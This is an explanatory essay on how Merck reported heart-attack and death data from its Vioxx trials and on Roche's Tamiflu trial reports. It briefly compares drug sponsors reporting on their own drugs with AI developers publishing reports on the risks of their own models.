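# Who controls drug safety data: the Vioxx and Tamiflu controversies and their bearing on AI developers' risk reports

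## How does a drug company's trial become a regulator's evidence?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to persuade a regulator that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, experiments that randomly assign people to receive the new drug or something else for comparison. The company, known as the sponsor, usually designs the trials, pays for them and analyses the results. AI developers now do something similar when they test their own models and publish their own accounts of the risks. Medicine has used this arrangement for decades, and two drugs, Vioxx and Tamiflu, led to long, well-documented disputes over who should see a sponsor's data.

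Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller from the American company Merck. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis and short-term pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers because they block two related enzymes. Vioxx mainly blocks one of them, and Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers. Doubts about its effect on the heart arose in 2000, when patients on Vioxx in a large trial called VIGOR had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. Merck sold the drug until September 2004, when another of its trials showed more heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx than on placebo. Lawsuits then made internal Merck documents public. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used them to compare what Merck knew, what it published and what it sent to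 the FDA.

Tamiflu is the brand name of oseltamivir, an influenza drug that the Swiss company Roche developed and sold. The FDA approved it in October 1999, and European approval followed in 2002. Governments later stockpiled it because they feared a pandemic. The British health department spent £424 million on it between 2006-07 and 2012-13, according to the UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*. The business case was based on the assumption that the drug would cut deaths and complications by 40 to 50%, as Chemistry World reported in *UK committee asks government to think again on Tamiflu*. Experts agreed only that the drug shortens the illness. They disputed whether it prevents serious complications and deaths, as the National Audit Office noted in *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). Reviewers from Cochrane, an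 international network that pools and appraises medical evidence, spent years trying to get Roche's full trial reports so they could settle the question.

### From protocol to label

In a hypothetical trial from the late 1990s, a company gives a new painkiller to 1,000 people with arthritis and a placebo, or dummy pill, to another 1,000, and follows them all for a year.

The company's physicians and statisticians first write the protocol, which sets out who may enter the trial, what dose they take, which outcome is the main one and how the analysts will count it. The doctors at each clinic read it, as do the regulator and the institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must agree before a clinic enrols anyone. The public seldom saw a protocol at that time. The United States opened a trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000 but did not require companies to post even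 basic results until September 2008, as van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and colleagues recount in *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* (2012).

At every visit, a doctor or nurse fills in a case report form with the patient's blood pressure, laboratory results and any medical problems since the last visit. The trial is blinded, meaning that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which pill the patient is taking. The forms go to the company, whose staff check them and enter them into a database of individual patient data. Anyone with these data could recompute any result of the trial. The company has the data from every clinic, while each clinic can read only its own patients' forms.

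After the last visit, the company matches the treatment codes to the records, and its statisticians produce tables, memoranda and slides, many of which no outsider ever reads. The company uses the tables to write a clinical study report, the full account of the trial for regulators. The report's format follows a guideline known as E3, from a body in which regulators and drug makers agree common standards. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* lists the contents of such a report as the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, summary results for all outcomes, and listings of individual patients' data, though not necessarily as a database that a computer can analyse. Cochrane reviewers obtained 16 of these reports on oseltamivir, which ran to 25,453 pages, or nearly 1,600 pages a report (*Open data 5 years on*).

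Around 2000, hardly anyone outside the company and the regulators could read a trial report, because sponsors and agencies kept most such material confidential. *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada* (2021) cites Vioxx as a notable case of what this confidentiality can conceal. The European Medicines Agency changed its policy in 2010 and began to release reports on request. The FDA, with few exceptions, continued to treat them as commercially confidential.

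The company next assembles an application containing its trial reports, its chemistry and animal studies, and its own summary of the drug's benefits and risks. The regulator's staff read the application, and in the United States the FDA may also give the summary to the outside experts on its advisory committees.

A journal article is optional. Company employees often write it with academic doctors, it runs to a few pages, and it is what a prescribing doctor is likely to see. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues point out that one trial can yield dozens of articles or none, and they cite a finding that more than half of the trials behind successful FDA applications were still unpublished five years after the drug's approval.

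The company also drafts the last document, the label, which is the official prescribing information with its warnings. In the United States, the company must annotate the draft to show which data support each statement, and the FDA decides on the final wording. The label is public, but it may summarize the data from the 2,000 patients in one sentence.

### What the regulators received around 2000

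The FDA and its European counterpart, now the European Medicines Agency (EMA), differed most in their requirements for patient records. *Content and format of an application* (2001), the rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations in force in April 2001, required a company to send reports of every study of the drug that it had sponsored, with tables giving the data on each patient in its main trials. The company also had to send the case report form for each patient who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone thought the drug was responsible. While the application was pending, it had to send safety update reports, the first four months after filing. The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the current version of the rule, still requires the tables and the forms.

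Thousands of pages of printed tables are of limited use to a statistician, so the FDA (1999) issued guidance in January 1999 asking companies that filed electronically to supply the tables as data files in the format of SAS, a statistical program. Reviewers could then analyse the data with their own software. Electronic filing was voluntary, and a notice in the Federal Register (1999) describes the agency's earlier guidance as help for applicants "wishing to make electronic submissions". Merck submitted SAS files to the FDA for the Vioxx trials that Psaty and Kronmal studied, and Kronmal used those files in his reanalysis.

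A regulator that has a company's trial files does not necessarily recompute the results. A researcher interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* praised the FDA for running its own patient-level analyses instead of relying on the company's, but described this as a practice of "the last few years". For 2000, it is safer to assume that FDA reviewers could check a company's count and did so when something caught their attention.

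European assessors had less to work with. In 2012, van Valkenhoef and colleagues described submissions to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national agencies as mainly text, with combined results from the applicant's own statistical analysis. The situation is unlikely to have been better a decade earlier, and it changed slowly afterwards. The EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, a web page about a pilot scheme that began in July 2022, still describes applicants as sending summaries, or patient listings as PDF files, and the agency acknowledges there that this can hinder analysis. EU law lets regulators request the underlying data, but an assessor has to see a reason to ask. By December 2023, the pilot had taken in five applications. In the EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83% of the participants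 who answered a survey saw some added value in having the data from the start, and one benefit they listed was insight "not apparent in summarised data".

### How analysts count harm

Suppose that in the invented trial 30 people in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group have a heart attack during the year. The relative risk is the event rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the placebo group, here 30 in 1,000 over 12 in 1,000, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common heart attacks are, so it helps to give the difference between the rates as well, which here is 18 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 people treated for a year.

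A hazard ratio compares the rates of an event in two groups, taking account of when the events occur. At each point in the trial, the analyst compares the rates among people still under follow-up who have not yet had the event, then combines these comparisons into one number. The method works well even when some patients leave early. It works best when the ratio stays fairly constant over time. If a drug causes harm only after long use, a single figure for the whole trial will understate the later danger.

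Thirty and 12 are small numbers, and chance could have shifted either. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from 1.29 to 4.85, which excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation. An interval that included 1 would not show that the drug was safe, because companies often size trials to measure pain relief, and such trials may record too few heart attacks to distinguish a doubled risk from no added risk.

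Someone also has to decide which cases count as heart attacks. In event adjudication, a panel of physicians reads the hospital records and applies a written definition without knowing what the patient was taking. This removes wrong diagnoses, but the result depends on which cases reach the panel. Counting total deaths requires no judgement about causes, so the count is harder to dispute.

The remaining choice is how long to keep counting events. Suppose the new painkiller raises blood pressure and makes some people feel ill, so 300 people in the drug group stop taking their pills, compared with 100 in the placebo group. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that occur while patients are taking their pills or within a short period afterwards, often 14 days. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every event in everyone who entered the trial, including events after they stop taking their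 pills, and keeps each person in the group they were randomly assigned to.

| Counting rule | Heart attacks, drug (1,000 people) | Heart attacks, placebo (1,000 people) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-treatment, with a 14-day window | 12 | 9 | 1.33 (0.56 to 3.15) |
| Intention-to-treat, full year | 30 | 12 | 2.50 (1.29 to 4.85) |

Both rows come from the same patients and the same database. The first looks like noise and the second like a dangerous drug. (A careful analyst would also allow for the shorter time that the drug group spent on its pills. That raises the first ratio somewhat, but the 18 later heart attacks stay out of it.)

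On-treatment counting can be the more sensitive method if the harm ends when the patient stops the drug, as Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge. Suppose there are 20 heart attacks in the drug group and 10 in the control group during treatment, then 10 in each group afterwards. The on-treatment ratio is 2, but including the later events lowers it to 1.5. However, on-treatment counting systematically understates harm that continues after patients stop the drug, and it is misleading when the drug causes the patients it is harming to drop out. Psaty and Kronmal recommend that every trial also analyse safety by intention-to-treat, even if the protocol specifies on-treatment counting.

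### Who watches while the trial runs

When 42 heart attacks are spread across 50 clinics, the average clinic sees fewer than one, and its doctors do not know which patients are taking the drug. To notice a harm before the trial ends, someone has to compare the treatment groups using results from all the clinics. A data and safety monitoring board does this. It is an independent committee, usually of physicians and a statistician, that sees unblinded results at intervals and can recommend stopping the trial. The people running the trial stay blinded so that the emerging results cannot affect how they treat patients or record events.

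American rules did not require most sponsors to have a monitoring board. Psaty and Kronmal think every large trial should have one, because nothing else monitors safety adequately. Individual adverse event reports to the FDA are not enough, and the agency itself relies on the sponsor and the board to alert it to problems. Kronmal had been a paid expert for plaintiffs suing over Vioxx, which is a reason to treat the pair's judgements about Merck with care, but the argument for monitoring boards does not depend on those judgements.

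### Why companies test their own drugs

Since 1962, American law has required a company seeking approval for a drug to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. Under an FDA regulation, reports of well-controlled trials are the primary basis for deciding whether the company has done so, and a company that submits no trials does not get approval. The 2001 rules also rewarded companies for sponsoring trials. To claim a period of exclusive marketing based on new trials, a company had to show that it had conducted or sponsored them. If it was not the official sponsor, it could submit an accountant's statement that it had paid at least half the cost.

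Large trials are also expensive. One of Merck's Vioxx trials, in people with mild cognitive impairment, enrolled 1,457 patients at 46 American sites. Merck extended it from two years to four because too few patients were developing Alzheimer's disease to show whether the drug had an effect. Few universities could pay for a trial like that, and taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to test a product that somebody else will sell. The company also knows the drug best, because it made the molecule, tested it in animals and ran the first small studies in people.

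The sponsor, which has the most to gain from a good result, chooses the comparison drug, the length of the trial and the rule for counting events, and largely decides what to publish. Psaty and Kronmal add that company directors owe shareholders a return, and they conclude that this interest disqualifies a sponsor from acting as a monitoring board or an ethics committee. They would let sponsors keep funding trials but have independent investigators run them.

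European regulators have disputed part of this. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) agree that trial data should not count as a commercial secret, but they deny that outside analysts are free of conflicts. Academics want publications and attention, and "more often than not, ego trumps money". Regulators routinely inspect sponsors' data and analyses, and the paper asks whether independent researchers would accept the same scrutiny. This is a fair point about academics, and also a reason to let several parties hold the data, since a rival with the same files can expose a bad reanalysis. Around 2000, only those with the patient records could check the choice between the two rows of the table above: the sponsor, the FDA and, in Europe, any agency that requested the records.

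## What did the VIGOR trial find about heart attacks, and how was it reported?

Merck started the VIGOR trial in January 1999, a few months before Vioxx went on sale. Vioxx had to carry the same warning about ulcers and stomach bleeding as older painkillers, and Merck hoped a large trial showing fewer ulcers would persuade the FDA to remove the warning from its label. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but four to five times as many heart attacks. In 2006 the trial's authors and the editors who had published their article were still arguing over how it had presented the heart attack results.

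### The design

Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results as *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries had enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Of these, 4,047 were randomly assigned to take 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to take 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The median follow-up was nine months, and the longest was 13.

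Fifty milligrams was twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. A high dose tests stomach safety rigorously, but any harm it reveals is open to dispute because most patients would take less. Li, the FDA's statistician, was unwilling to treat the dose as a worst case, and pointed out in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* that nobody yet knew what dose patients with rheumatoid arthritis would need.

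The trial had no placebo group, so it could measure the difference in heart attack rates between the two drugs but could not show which drug had caused it.

The protocol excluded anyone who needed aspirin, had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year, or had had a stroke in the previous two years. Doctors give low-dose aspirin to people with heart disease because it makes blood less likely to clot, so these rules kept out many of the patients most likely to have a heart attack. Even so, about 4% of the participants had a history, such as angina or an older heart attack, that met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin, but they were not taking it.

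A steering committee of 14 people, two of them Merck employees, oversaw the design, the analysis and the drafting of the article. The trial also had an independent data and safety monitoring board. Separate committees, blind to treatment, adjudicated the heart attacks and strokes, because the investigators thought that naproxen might thin the blood and rofecoxib would not. The investigators planned to pool those events later with events from other trials. The study design did not specify a separate analysis of them for VIGOR, which mattered later in arguments about what Merck had decided in advance.

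### Fewer bleeds, more heart attacks

In the trial, 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen had a confirmed stomach event, meaning an ulcer with symptoms, a perforation, an obstruction or a bleed. Li's review gives a relative risk of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.64. Complicated events (perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds) numbered 16 on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen, a relative risk of 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78). These counts cover only events during treatment or within 14 days of stopping it. That limit made little difference here, as it excluded 16 later events, six on rofecoxib and ten on naproxen. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, reported the trial authors' estimate that treating 41 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would prevent one stomach event.

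Over the whole trial, 20 heart attacks occurred on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, according to *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the editorial in which the journal's editors later questioned the article. Follow-up totalled 2,698 patient-years on rofecoxib and 2,699 on naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for a year, or two patients followed for six months each.) That makes 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.15 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00.

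Merck's main analysis used a wider category, serious events caused by blood clots, which includes strokes as well as heart attacks. Li reports that 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen had such an event, a ratio of 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06). The rates in the table below come from Li, from Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) and, for heart attacks, from the editors' counts.

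| Outcome | Rofecoxib: patients or events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Naproxen: patients or events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Rofecoxib minus naproxen, per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach events | 56 (2.08) | 121 (4.49) | 2.41 fewer |
| Complicated stomach events | 16 (0.59) | 37 (1.37) | 0.78 fewer |
| Heart attacks | 20 (0.74) | 4 (0.15) | 0.59 more |
| Serious clot-related events | 45 (1.67) | 19 (0.70) | 0.97 more |
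| Serious adverse events of any kind | 378 (14.48) | 315 (11.97) | 2.51 more |

The rows overlap, so their figures can't be added together. If 1,000 patients like these took rofecoxib for a year instead of naproxen, about eight fewer would have a complicated stomach event and about six more would have a heart attack. About ten more would have a heart attack, stroke or other clot, which is more than the number of complicated stomach events avoided.

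Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist, weighed the risks differently in the correspondence on *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a critical BMJ article by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues. He argued that for most patients the danger of an ulcer, bleed or perforation was much greater than the danger to the heart. VIGOR supports him if every symptomatic ulcer counts, since 24 fewer stomach events per 1,000 patients is far more than six extra heart attacks, but not if only complicated ulcers count. The last row of the table also weakens his case, because serious adverse events of every kind, including stomach bleeds, were more common on Vioxx, with a relative risk of 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40).

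The deaths in VIGOR don't clearly show whether one drug was safer than the other. Twenty-two patients died on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, and the authors reported that 0.2% of each group died from cardiovascular causes.

### What a reader of the article saw

Bombardier and colleagues reported the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but reported heart attacks as the risk on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. The abstract therefore gave relative risks of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the first two in favour of rofecoxib and the third against it. A relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen is equivalent to one of 5 for rofecoxib, and the abstract correctly stated which group had fewer heart attacks. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, a 2021 analysis in a law journal, Berman finds no good reason for the switch. The most likely reason is that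 it matched the VIGOR authors' belief that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, and it made that belief look like a finding of the trial.

The abstract mentions the heart attacks as well as the text, so Berman is too harsh when he also complains that the authors buried their only statement about them in the text. But he is right that the paper gave them much less space than the stomach events, which had a graph over time and tables of rates. The heart attacks had a few sentences under the heading "General Safety".

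Those sentences gave the percentage of patients who had heart attacks, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, but not the counts, which were 17 and four. The percentages were rounded to one decimal place. In groups of this size, 0.4% could mean 15 to 18 patients and 0.1% could mean three to six, so a reader could calculate a ratio as low as 2.5 or as high as 6.

The total of 17 is lower than the 20 in the table above because the authors left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib, that occurred after a cut-off date. The editors gave the figures with and without these three.

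| Patients | Rofecoxib: heart attacks (patient-years) | Naproxen: heart attacks (patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the three cases | 17 (2,315) | 4 (2,316) | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Everyone, with the three cases | 20 (2,698) | 4 (2,699) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No indication for aspirin, without the three cases | 9 (2,220) | 4 (2,224) | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
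| No indication for aspirin, with the three cases | 12 (2,593) | 4 (2,597) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Including the three omitted heart attacks would not have changed the rounded inverted ratio, because four divided by 17 (0.24) and four divided by 20 (0.20) both round to 0.2. It would have raised the percentage from 0.4% to 0.5%.

The lower half of the table covers a claim that mattered to prescribers. The authors wrote that the 4% of patients who should have been on aspirin accounted for 38% of the patients with heart attacks (eight of the 21, and all eight were on rofecoxib), and that the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not significant among everyone else. A doctor could conclude that the problem was limited to a small, identifiable group and that aspirin might solve it. Boers thought aspirin would not help much, because a patient taking it probably loses the stomach benefit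 that was the reason for choosing a drug like Vioxx.

All three omitted cases were patients with no indication for aspirin. Including them raises the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.00, and the editors concluded that the article's distinction between the two groups was misleading. The authors could still have written "not significant" based on their own figures, since the interval still barely includes 1. The bigger fault was to offer a comparison of nine heart attacks with four as reassurance. Li's review tests the same question better because it includes all serious clot-related events, which gives it more events to compare. Among patients with no indication for aspirin, the risk on rofecoxib was 1.89 times the risk on naproxen (1.03 to 3.45). Li used a submission that Merck had made in June 2000, five months before the article appeared.

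### The cut-off date

Merck stopped counting heart attacks on 10 February 2000 but kept counting stomach events after that date. CMAJ (2006), the Canadian medical journal, put the gap at a month, while Thomas Schnitzer, one of the authors, recalled "two weeks or so" in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). A month is more plausible, because two extra weeks for 4,047 patients would add at most about 155 patient-years, and the editors' tables, which rest partly on estimates, show an additional 383.

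The authors and Merck defended the omission by saying that the cut-off was prespecified. Investigators are supposed to decide when to stop counting before they see the results, so that nobody can later choose a date that improves them, and Schnitzer called this a cardinal rule of clinical research. But the study design had no separate analysis of heart attacks, so it is hard to see how it could have contained a cut-off date for one. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told CMAJ that the monitoring board noticed a trend in cardiovascular events shortly before the trial closed, and that Merck then set an earlier cut-off for them so that the adjudicators could finish in time. (Schnitzer said that the board chose the date.) The academic authors later reviewed the matter and were satisfied that Merck had made the decision before the three heart attacks happened.

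That account may well be correct. On that account, Merck set the date late in the trial, after a warning about the heart but without knowing about the three cases. It also means that the analysis favoured the drug in the last month by counting prevented ulcers but not heart attacks. In 2006 the editors called this an "untenable feature of trial design" and objected that nobody had told them about the two dates. Bombardier replied that journals did not normally report cut-off dates at the time.

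A cut-off rule protects the main analysis, but it doesn't prevent anyone from adding a sentence saying that three more heart attacks occurred in the following month, all on rofecoxib. The editors' strongest evidence on this point is a Merck memorandum of 5 July 2000, disclosed in the Vioxx lawsuits, which listed the three cases. At least two of the authors knew of these cases at least two weeks before the authors submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication.

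The authors have the stronger argument on the numbers. Schnitzer said that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and the confidence intervals support this. The extra month wasn't unusual either. At the rate of the preceding months, 383 more patient-years on rofecoxib would produce about 2.8 heart attacks, and there were three. On naproxen, the expected number was less than one, and there were none. The earlier counts of 17 and four heart attacks already showed the essential fact, a roughly fourfold risk, but the article did not print those counts.

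David Egilman and Adam Presler, who had helped to write the BMJ article, made a more serious allegation in the correspondence that followed it. They wrote that the monitoring board told Merck in December 1999 to analyse the cardiovascular events in VIGOR, and that a week later Merck removed 21 diagnoses from the list of events that went to the adjudicators and backdated the change to October. Both men had worked for plaintiffs suing Merck, Egilman as an expert witness and Presler as a consultant. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, had said in an earlier letter that independent experts adjudicated the events blind. That is true, but it doesn't address the complaint about which events the experts received.

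The deleted diagnoses included heart failure and fluid in the lungs, which are not blood clots, so there may have been a good reason to remove them. Li's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Li counted every cardiovascular event that the investigators considered serious, whether or not the adjudicators had seen it, and found 111 patients on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen, a ratio of 2.22. The ratio in the adjudicated count was 2.37. The narrower list left the relative risk about the same but more than halved the number of patients who appeared to have been harmed.

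### The missing table

The three heart attacks came up during revision. The editors had a separate complaint about the first version of the manuscript, which the authors submitted on 18 May 2000. The editors worked out from a computer diskette that someone had deleted cardiovascular data two days before submission. Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, told the news service HealthDay that a Merck editor had made the deletions, which included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths (*New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*).

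Schnitzer says the deleted table was empty and therefore concealed nothing, which contradicts the other account of its contents. Even on Schnitzer's account, the draft had a place for a table of cardiovascular results that the submitted manuscript lacked. The editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that a safety article should have covered stomach and heart events in roughly equal proportions, with tables and a figure for each. They could have asked for such a table in 2000, when the abstract they had reported a fivefold difference in heart attacks.

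### Did naproxen protect the heart?

The authors attributed the difference in heart attacks between the two groups to naproxen, which they argued had prevented some. Naproxen blocks two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, rely on COX-1, which aspirin also blocks. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and does not affect platelets. On this theory, rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, and the patients taking it lacked the protection that naproxen gave the other group.

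Merck argued this at greater length in its briefing for the outside experts who advised the FDA in February 2001. It accepted that naproxen might have protected patients or rofecoxib might have promoted clots, and gave several reasons for preferring the first explanation. In laboratory studies, naproxen suppressed platelets for the whole interval between doses, while other painkillers had weaker or shorter effects. VIGOR patients on naproxen had more bruises and nosebleeds, which was consistent with their blood clotting less easily. Merck also found no significant difference in clot-related events when it compared rofecoxib with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen, across eight arthritis trials with 5,435 patients and two trials in about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease.

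This was a reasonable hypothesis in 2000, but if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks. Berman quotes Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer who reviewed the cardiovascular data, as noting that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea. The reassuring arthritis trials were also a weak test of rofecoxib's heart risk, because patients took an average of about 25 mg, half the VIGOR dose, and Li notes that three of the eight trials lasted only six weeks.

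Some of VIGOR's other results fit the theory badly. Twenty-eight patients on rofecoxib dropped out because of high blood pressure, against six on naproxen, a relative risk of 4.67 (1.93 to 11.28). Naproxen's effect on platelets cannot explain this difference, because thinning the blood doesn't lower blood pressure. Heart failure affected 19 patients on rofecoxib and nine on naproxen, a difference that chance could explain. Merck also conceded in its briefing that COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping, and that blocking COX-2 might in theory promote clots.

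Both explanations could be true, since naproxen might have prevented some heart attacks while rofecoxib caused others. A trial with no placebo group could not show how many of each there were. The authors had grounds for discussing protection by naproxen as one possibility, but they reported this more comfortable possibility as the result by writing of "a reduction" on naproxen and choosing the ratio to match.

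### The editors and the authors

The editors published their expression of concern online on 8 December 2005 and asked the authors for a correction. The jury in the third Vioxx trial had just heard closing arguments, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Merck replied that the article was fair and accurate and that the three heart attacks did not change the article's conclusions. The company also said it had given the data to the FDA in 2000 and presented them in public at the agency's advisory committee in February 2001.

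The editors did not dispute the public disclosure. They wrote in their editorial that they learned of the extra cases from the FDA in 2001, but that the July memorandum changed their minds. Until they saw it in November 2005, they had assumed that the heart attacks came to light too late for the article. Mayer emphasized that Curfman had admitted under oath to knowing about the cases since 2001. Egilman and Presler answered that knowing the cases existed is different from knowing when Merck had them, and on this narrow point they are right.

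The delay still reflects poorly on the journal. James Wright, a Canadian drug researcher who was also an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ that the editors should have reacted in February 2001. Even without the memorandum, they could have seen that the published article was out of date and asked the authors when they had learned of the three cases. Schnitzer suspected that the editors acted in 2005 because plaintiffs' lawyers had subpoenaed one of them. That may be true, but the editors' motives don't change the date of the memorandum.

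Merck disclosed the three heart attacks to the FDA within the year, and they were in the FDA's public papers less than three months after the article came out, so the company did not hide them from everyone. But a doctor who relied on the journal would not have found them there until December 2005, more than a year after Merck withdrew the drug.

The academic authors were in much the same position as that doctor. Schnitzer said that the investigators outside Merck did not learn of the extra cases until six months after publication. If so, only the article's two Merck authors knew of them before then. Twelve of the 14 steering committee members came from outside Merck, and the committee formally oversaw the analysis and drafting, but its members relied on Merck to tell them what the database contained. Schnitzer, who was by then leading trials for a company that had a technology deal with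 Merck, did not think this was a serious problem, because the late cases fell outside the study as defined.

The editors reaffirmed their concern in February 2006 and printed the replies. Fox News' *Authors Stand by Vioxx Study* reported that eleven authors from outside Merck stood by the article, and that Merck insisted in a separate letter that it had made full and appropriate disclosures. The journal had attached an expression of concern to an article only twice before, and this was the first time the authors had refused to correct or retract.

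## What did Merck's Alzheimer's trials show about deaths, and what was the FDA given?

In February 2001, Merck argued that naproxen explained the heart attacks in VIGOR. Some of its best evidence came from two trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo in people with memory problems or early Alzheimer's disease. By Merck's count of September 2000, slightly fewer patients had serious clot-related events on Vioxx (relative risk 0.85, 0.53 to 1.35). In April 2001, a Merck statistician counted deaths from all causes in the same trials and found almost three times as many on Vioxx. The FDA received a different count of deaths that July and questioned it even though the gap was smaller.

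### The trials

Merck ran three trials to test whether Vioxx, an anti-inflammatory drug, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's, because researchers suspected that inflammation contributes to the disease. All three compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose, with a placebo, so a protective effect of the comparison drug could not explain any difference between the groups.

Protocol 078, the trial in mild cognitive impairment that Merck extended from two years to four, enrolled 1,457 elderly people between April 1998 and March 2000. Protocol 091 enrolled 692 people over 50 with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease. It lasted a year, followed by a three-month withdrawal phase, and NEJM Clinician reports that 521 participants completed it. Protocol 126 was similar to 091 and had 758 patients. Merck stopped it in March 2001 because 091 had shown no benefit, and never published the details.

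In trial 078, patients on Vioxx were more likely than those on placebo to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, with a hazard ratio of 1.46 (1.09 to 1.94). Merck doubted this result because none of the trial's secondary measures supported it. Even so, neither of the two published trials showed a benefit to weigh against any harm.

Merck tracked patients in these trials after they stopped taking their pills, which it had not done in its arthritis trials. According to Psaty and Kronmal, the safety analysis plan was based on intention-to-treat. But Merck did not set up a data and safety monitoring board for trial 078.

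### Three counts of the same deaths

In the memorandum of 8 April 2001, the statistician counted deaths by intention-to-treat, which included deaths among people who had stopped taking their pills. In trial 091, 13 patients had died on Vioxx and three on placebo, a hazard ratio of 4.43 (1.26 to 15.53). In trial 078, which was still running, 21 had died on Vioxx and nine on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.55 (1.17 to 5.56). Combining the trials and adjusting for age and sex gave a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77).

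In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a safety update report that listed 29 deaths on Vioxx (rofecoxib) and 17 on placebo. Merck concluded that a review of the deaths "does not identify a specific increased risk with rofecoxib".

Doctors had to wait for the journal articles to see the death counts. The 2004 article on trial 091 reported nine deaths on Vioxx and two on placebo during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. It called them all "non-drug related" and left out later deaths. The article on trial 078, *A randomized, double-blind, study of rofecoxib in patients with mild cognitive impairment* (2005), had eight Merck employees among its 11 authors. It reported 24 deaths on Vioxx and 15 on placebo over the same period, plus 17 on Vioxx and five on placebo among patients who had stopped treatment earlier. Neither article tested the difference statistically, and both described Vioxx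 as generally well tolerated.

The relative risks below are simple ratios of the percentages, without Merck's adjustment for age and sex.

| Version | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memorandum, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 (3.2%) | 12 of 1,078 (1.1%) | 2.86 (1.49 to 5.49) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 (2.7%) | 17 of 1,075 (1.6%) | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
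| The two articles, deaths on treatment or within 14 days | 33 of 1,071 (3.1%) | 17 of 1,078 (1.6%) | 1.95 (1.10 to 3.49) |
| The two articles, all reported deaths | 50 of 1,071 (4.7%) | 22 of 1,078 (2.0%) | 2.29 (1.40 to 3.75) |

Readers who added up the deaths in the 2005 article could see that about twice as many people had died on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug before the article was published.

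### Why the gap shrank in July

Psaty and Kronmal attributed the smaller gap to on-treatment counting. That is right for trial 078, where Merck replaced its April count with a count of deaths during treatment or in the following 14 days. The Vioxx total fell from 21 to 15, while the placebo total stayed at nine.

It is wrong for 091, where Merck made the window longer. The April count covered the year of the trial plus 14 days, and the July count covered the year plus three months. The longer window added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. (Merck's 2005 briefing for the FDA's advisers records three deaths in the withdrawal phase, all of them in people who had been on placebo throughout.)

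The July total therefore combined a long window for one trial with a short window for the other. The table shows what Merck would have reported if it had used the same kind of window for both. Deaths on Vioxx are listed first.

| Window | Trial 091 | Trial 078 | Total | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short for both | 9 and 2 | 15 and 9 | 24 and 11 | 2.20 (1.08 to 4.46) |
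| Long for 091, short for 078 (July 2001) | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
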